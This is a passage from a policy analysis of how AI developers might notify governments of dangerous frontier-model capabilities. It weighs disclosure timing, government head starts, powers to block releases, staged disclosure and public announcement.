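A notice during training gives defenders the most time, and an unfinished model is less useful to a government that wants to take it. But test results are less reliable at that stage, and officials can more easily influence what the company builds. Waiting until a model is ready for release reverses each of these effects. According to Nolan, the August framework calls for models as close to launch as possible, so the government receives something it can use immediately. A duty that applies only after an incident gives officials the least to exploit in advance, but somebody may already have been hurt by then.

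Who else has the model matters as much as the date. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compared three periods of government access before other trusted partners get the model: 30 days in the June order, 90 in the May draft, and the 14 that some industry officials wanted. Suppose anyone with the model can find a certain flaw on the first day, and the software's maker needs 21 days to fix it.

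| Government's head start | Days an agency could exploit the flaw |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 111 |
| 30 days | 51 |
| 14 days | 35 |
| None | 21 |

Giving software makers access to a model on the same day as the government would remove more than half of the time the agency has under the June order. It would also be less safe, because more people would have a dangerous model before officials had tested it. Under the order, officials are also meant to help choose which software makers get access, which is harder to do before they have seen the model.

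Officials could get around a late deadline by asking for an earlier look, and a company hoping for federal contracts may not feel free to refuse. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces". *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) describes the White House publicly pressing Meta to submit its models that June.

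### Whether it can stop a release

A notification duty can require only a report, or it can also let an official hold back the model. Officials who can't block releases have less to bargain with, but they may have to let a company release a dangerous model.

The June order provides no such power. But its clause against mandatory licensing covers only one section of the order, so it didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it.

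A narrow power to stop releases might therefore be safer than none. Congress could let an agency delay a release for two weeks if it gave technical reasons in writing, and require a judge to approve any extension. Congress could also forbid the agency to accept computing, staff or extra access in return for ending the delay. The company could then challenge a demand that it now has to satisfy in private. A government could still use export law instead of the new procedure unless Congress closed that route, but closing it would remove a tool that officials might need against foreign spies.

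### Building knowledge before powers

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should learn about AI now and mostly wait to regulate it. Officials are bad at predicting technology, so detailed rules written today would probably be wrong. But hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that doesn't start until a crisis will act clumsily. The paper proposes that governments spend heavily on testing, staff and security, protect whistleblowers, and require companies to report regularly. Reporting would be a small burden on the industry. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

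They consider the objection that a government with a new tool will look for reasons to use it. They answer that reports and tests don't let officials command anyone, and that a well-informed government can respond less heavy-handedly in an emergency. Because of the danger of concentrated power, they also leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They point out that the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic involved the kinds of action that a president might legitimately need in a real emergency. They suggest letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

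The difficulty is that the American officials who received this new knowledge could already give orders under the Defense Production Act. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House would probably direct any takeover. They would also rather send detailed reports to a federal agency than to the states, which lack the capacity to protect and use them. The states do lack that capacity, but this also makes a state's emergency office a fairly safe recipient.

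Keeping officials uninformed would not remove their existing powers to issue compulsory orders, and it might lead them to use those powers in a panic. The argument is strongest as a case for expanding reporting while narrowing those powers, for example by barring compulsory orders based on a safety report.

| Choice | Coordinated disclosure | Radical Optionality | June order and August framework |
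|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Test results, without training methods | Test results and security measures, with public summaries | Use of the model |
| Recipient | Clearinghouse, then defenders | Expert federal agency | Officials from several agencies, with the NSA choosing the models |
| Permitted use | As agreed, where legally feasible | No specific limit, but oversight by elected officials | "Appropriate" uses, under unpublished terms |
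| Timing | Soon after discovery, even during training | Regularly, starting now | Up to 30 days before other partners |
| Power to stop a release | None | None for now | None in the order, though export law remains |

### A notice too thin to act on

The main objection to all these limits is that removing the details a state could exploit may also leave it too little information to act on. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico, in an interview that O'Brien and colleagues quote, that Congress would need to know what the threat from frontier models was, and that being told to fear them wasn't enough to legislate on. The uranium committee did very little with Einstein's warning until British physicists supplied calculations. A company can also use a short form to withhold information. At an August event described by LawAI (2026), the organization's Mackenzie Arnold argued that voluntary reports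 had been insufficient and called for mandatory incident reports, backed by a power to investigate.

One reply is that many precautions don't require the dangerous details. A hospital can secure its remote-access software without seeing the attack code, and a company that makes DNA to order can improve its screening without the design for a virus. This reply is convincing for warnings but less convincing for expensive or unpopular measures, since an agency is unlikely to shut down a power plant for repairs because of a five-sentence notice.

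For those cases, the law could allow disclosure in stages. The agency would start with the thin notice and could request more by stating in writing what it needed and why. An independent tester could also use the model and confirm the developer's claim without giving the agency access. Winter and Bullock support independent audits once basic reporting is in place. Disclosure in stages would cause delay, perhaps a week or two in a crisis, and a tester that depended on the developer for work might be too lenient. But the agency would get the evidence it needed to act, and there would be a record of what it had requested.

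### Telling everyone at once

A company could also announce that its model has a capability while keeping the flaws and the model private. The thin notice above could be published with few changes. No agency would then know about the model before others did, and courts, legislators and the likely victims could prepare. Publication would also answer the complaint in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British think tank RUSI, that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

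But when a capability is made public, foreign governments and criminals learn what to steal. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers either don't know about a capability or can't get it. Publication removes the first protection, so the defenders' time then depends on how well the company guards its weights. Other developers would also learn that the capability is possible and might hurry to match it.

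Publicity can also lead the state to intervene. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert Alex Stamos partly blamed the export order on Anthropic's own publicity about Mythos, as Peter Girnus did. Publication also doesn't prevent exclusive use. Everyone could read about Mythos in April, but only the NSA and a few dozen other organizations could use it.

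Delaying publication would keep some of the benefits of both approaches. The developer could send the thin notice to a civilian agency and to congressional committees from both parties, and publish it 30 days later. Makers of critical software would learn of the relevant flaws immediately. If the agency wanted to keep the capability secret longer, it would have to persuade the committees, which would already know about the model and could ask who had been using it.
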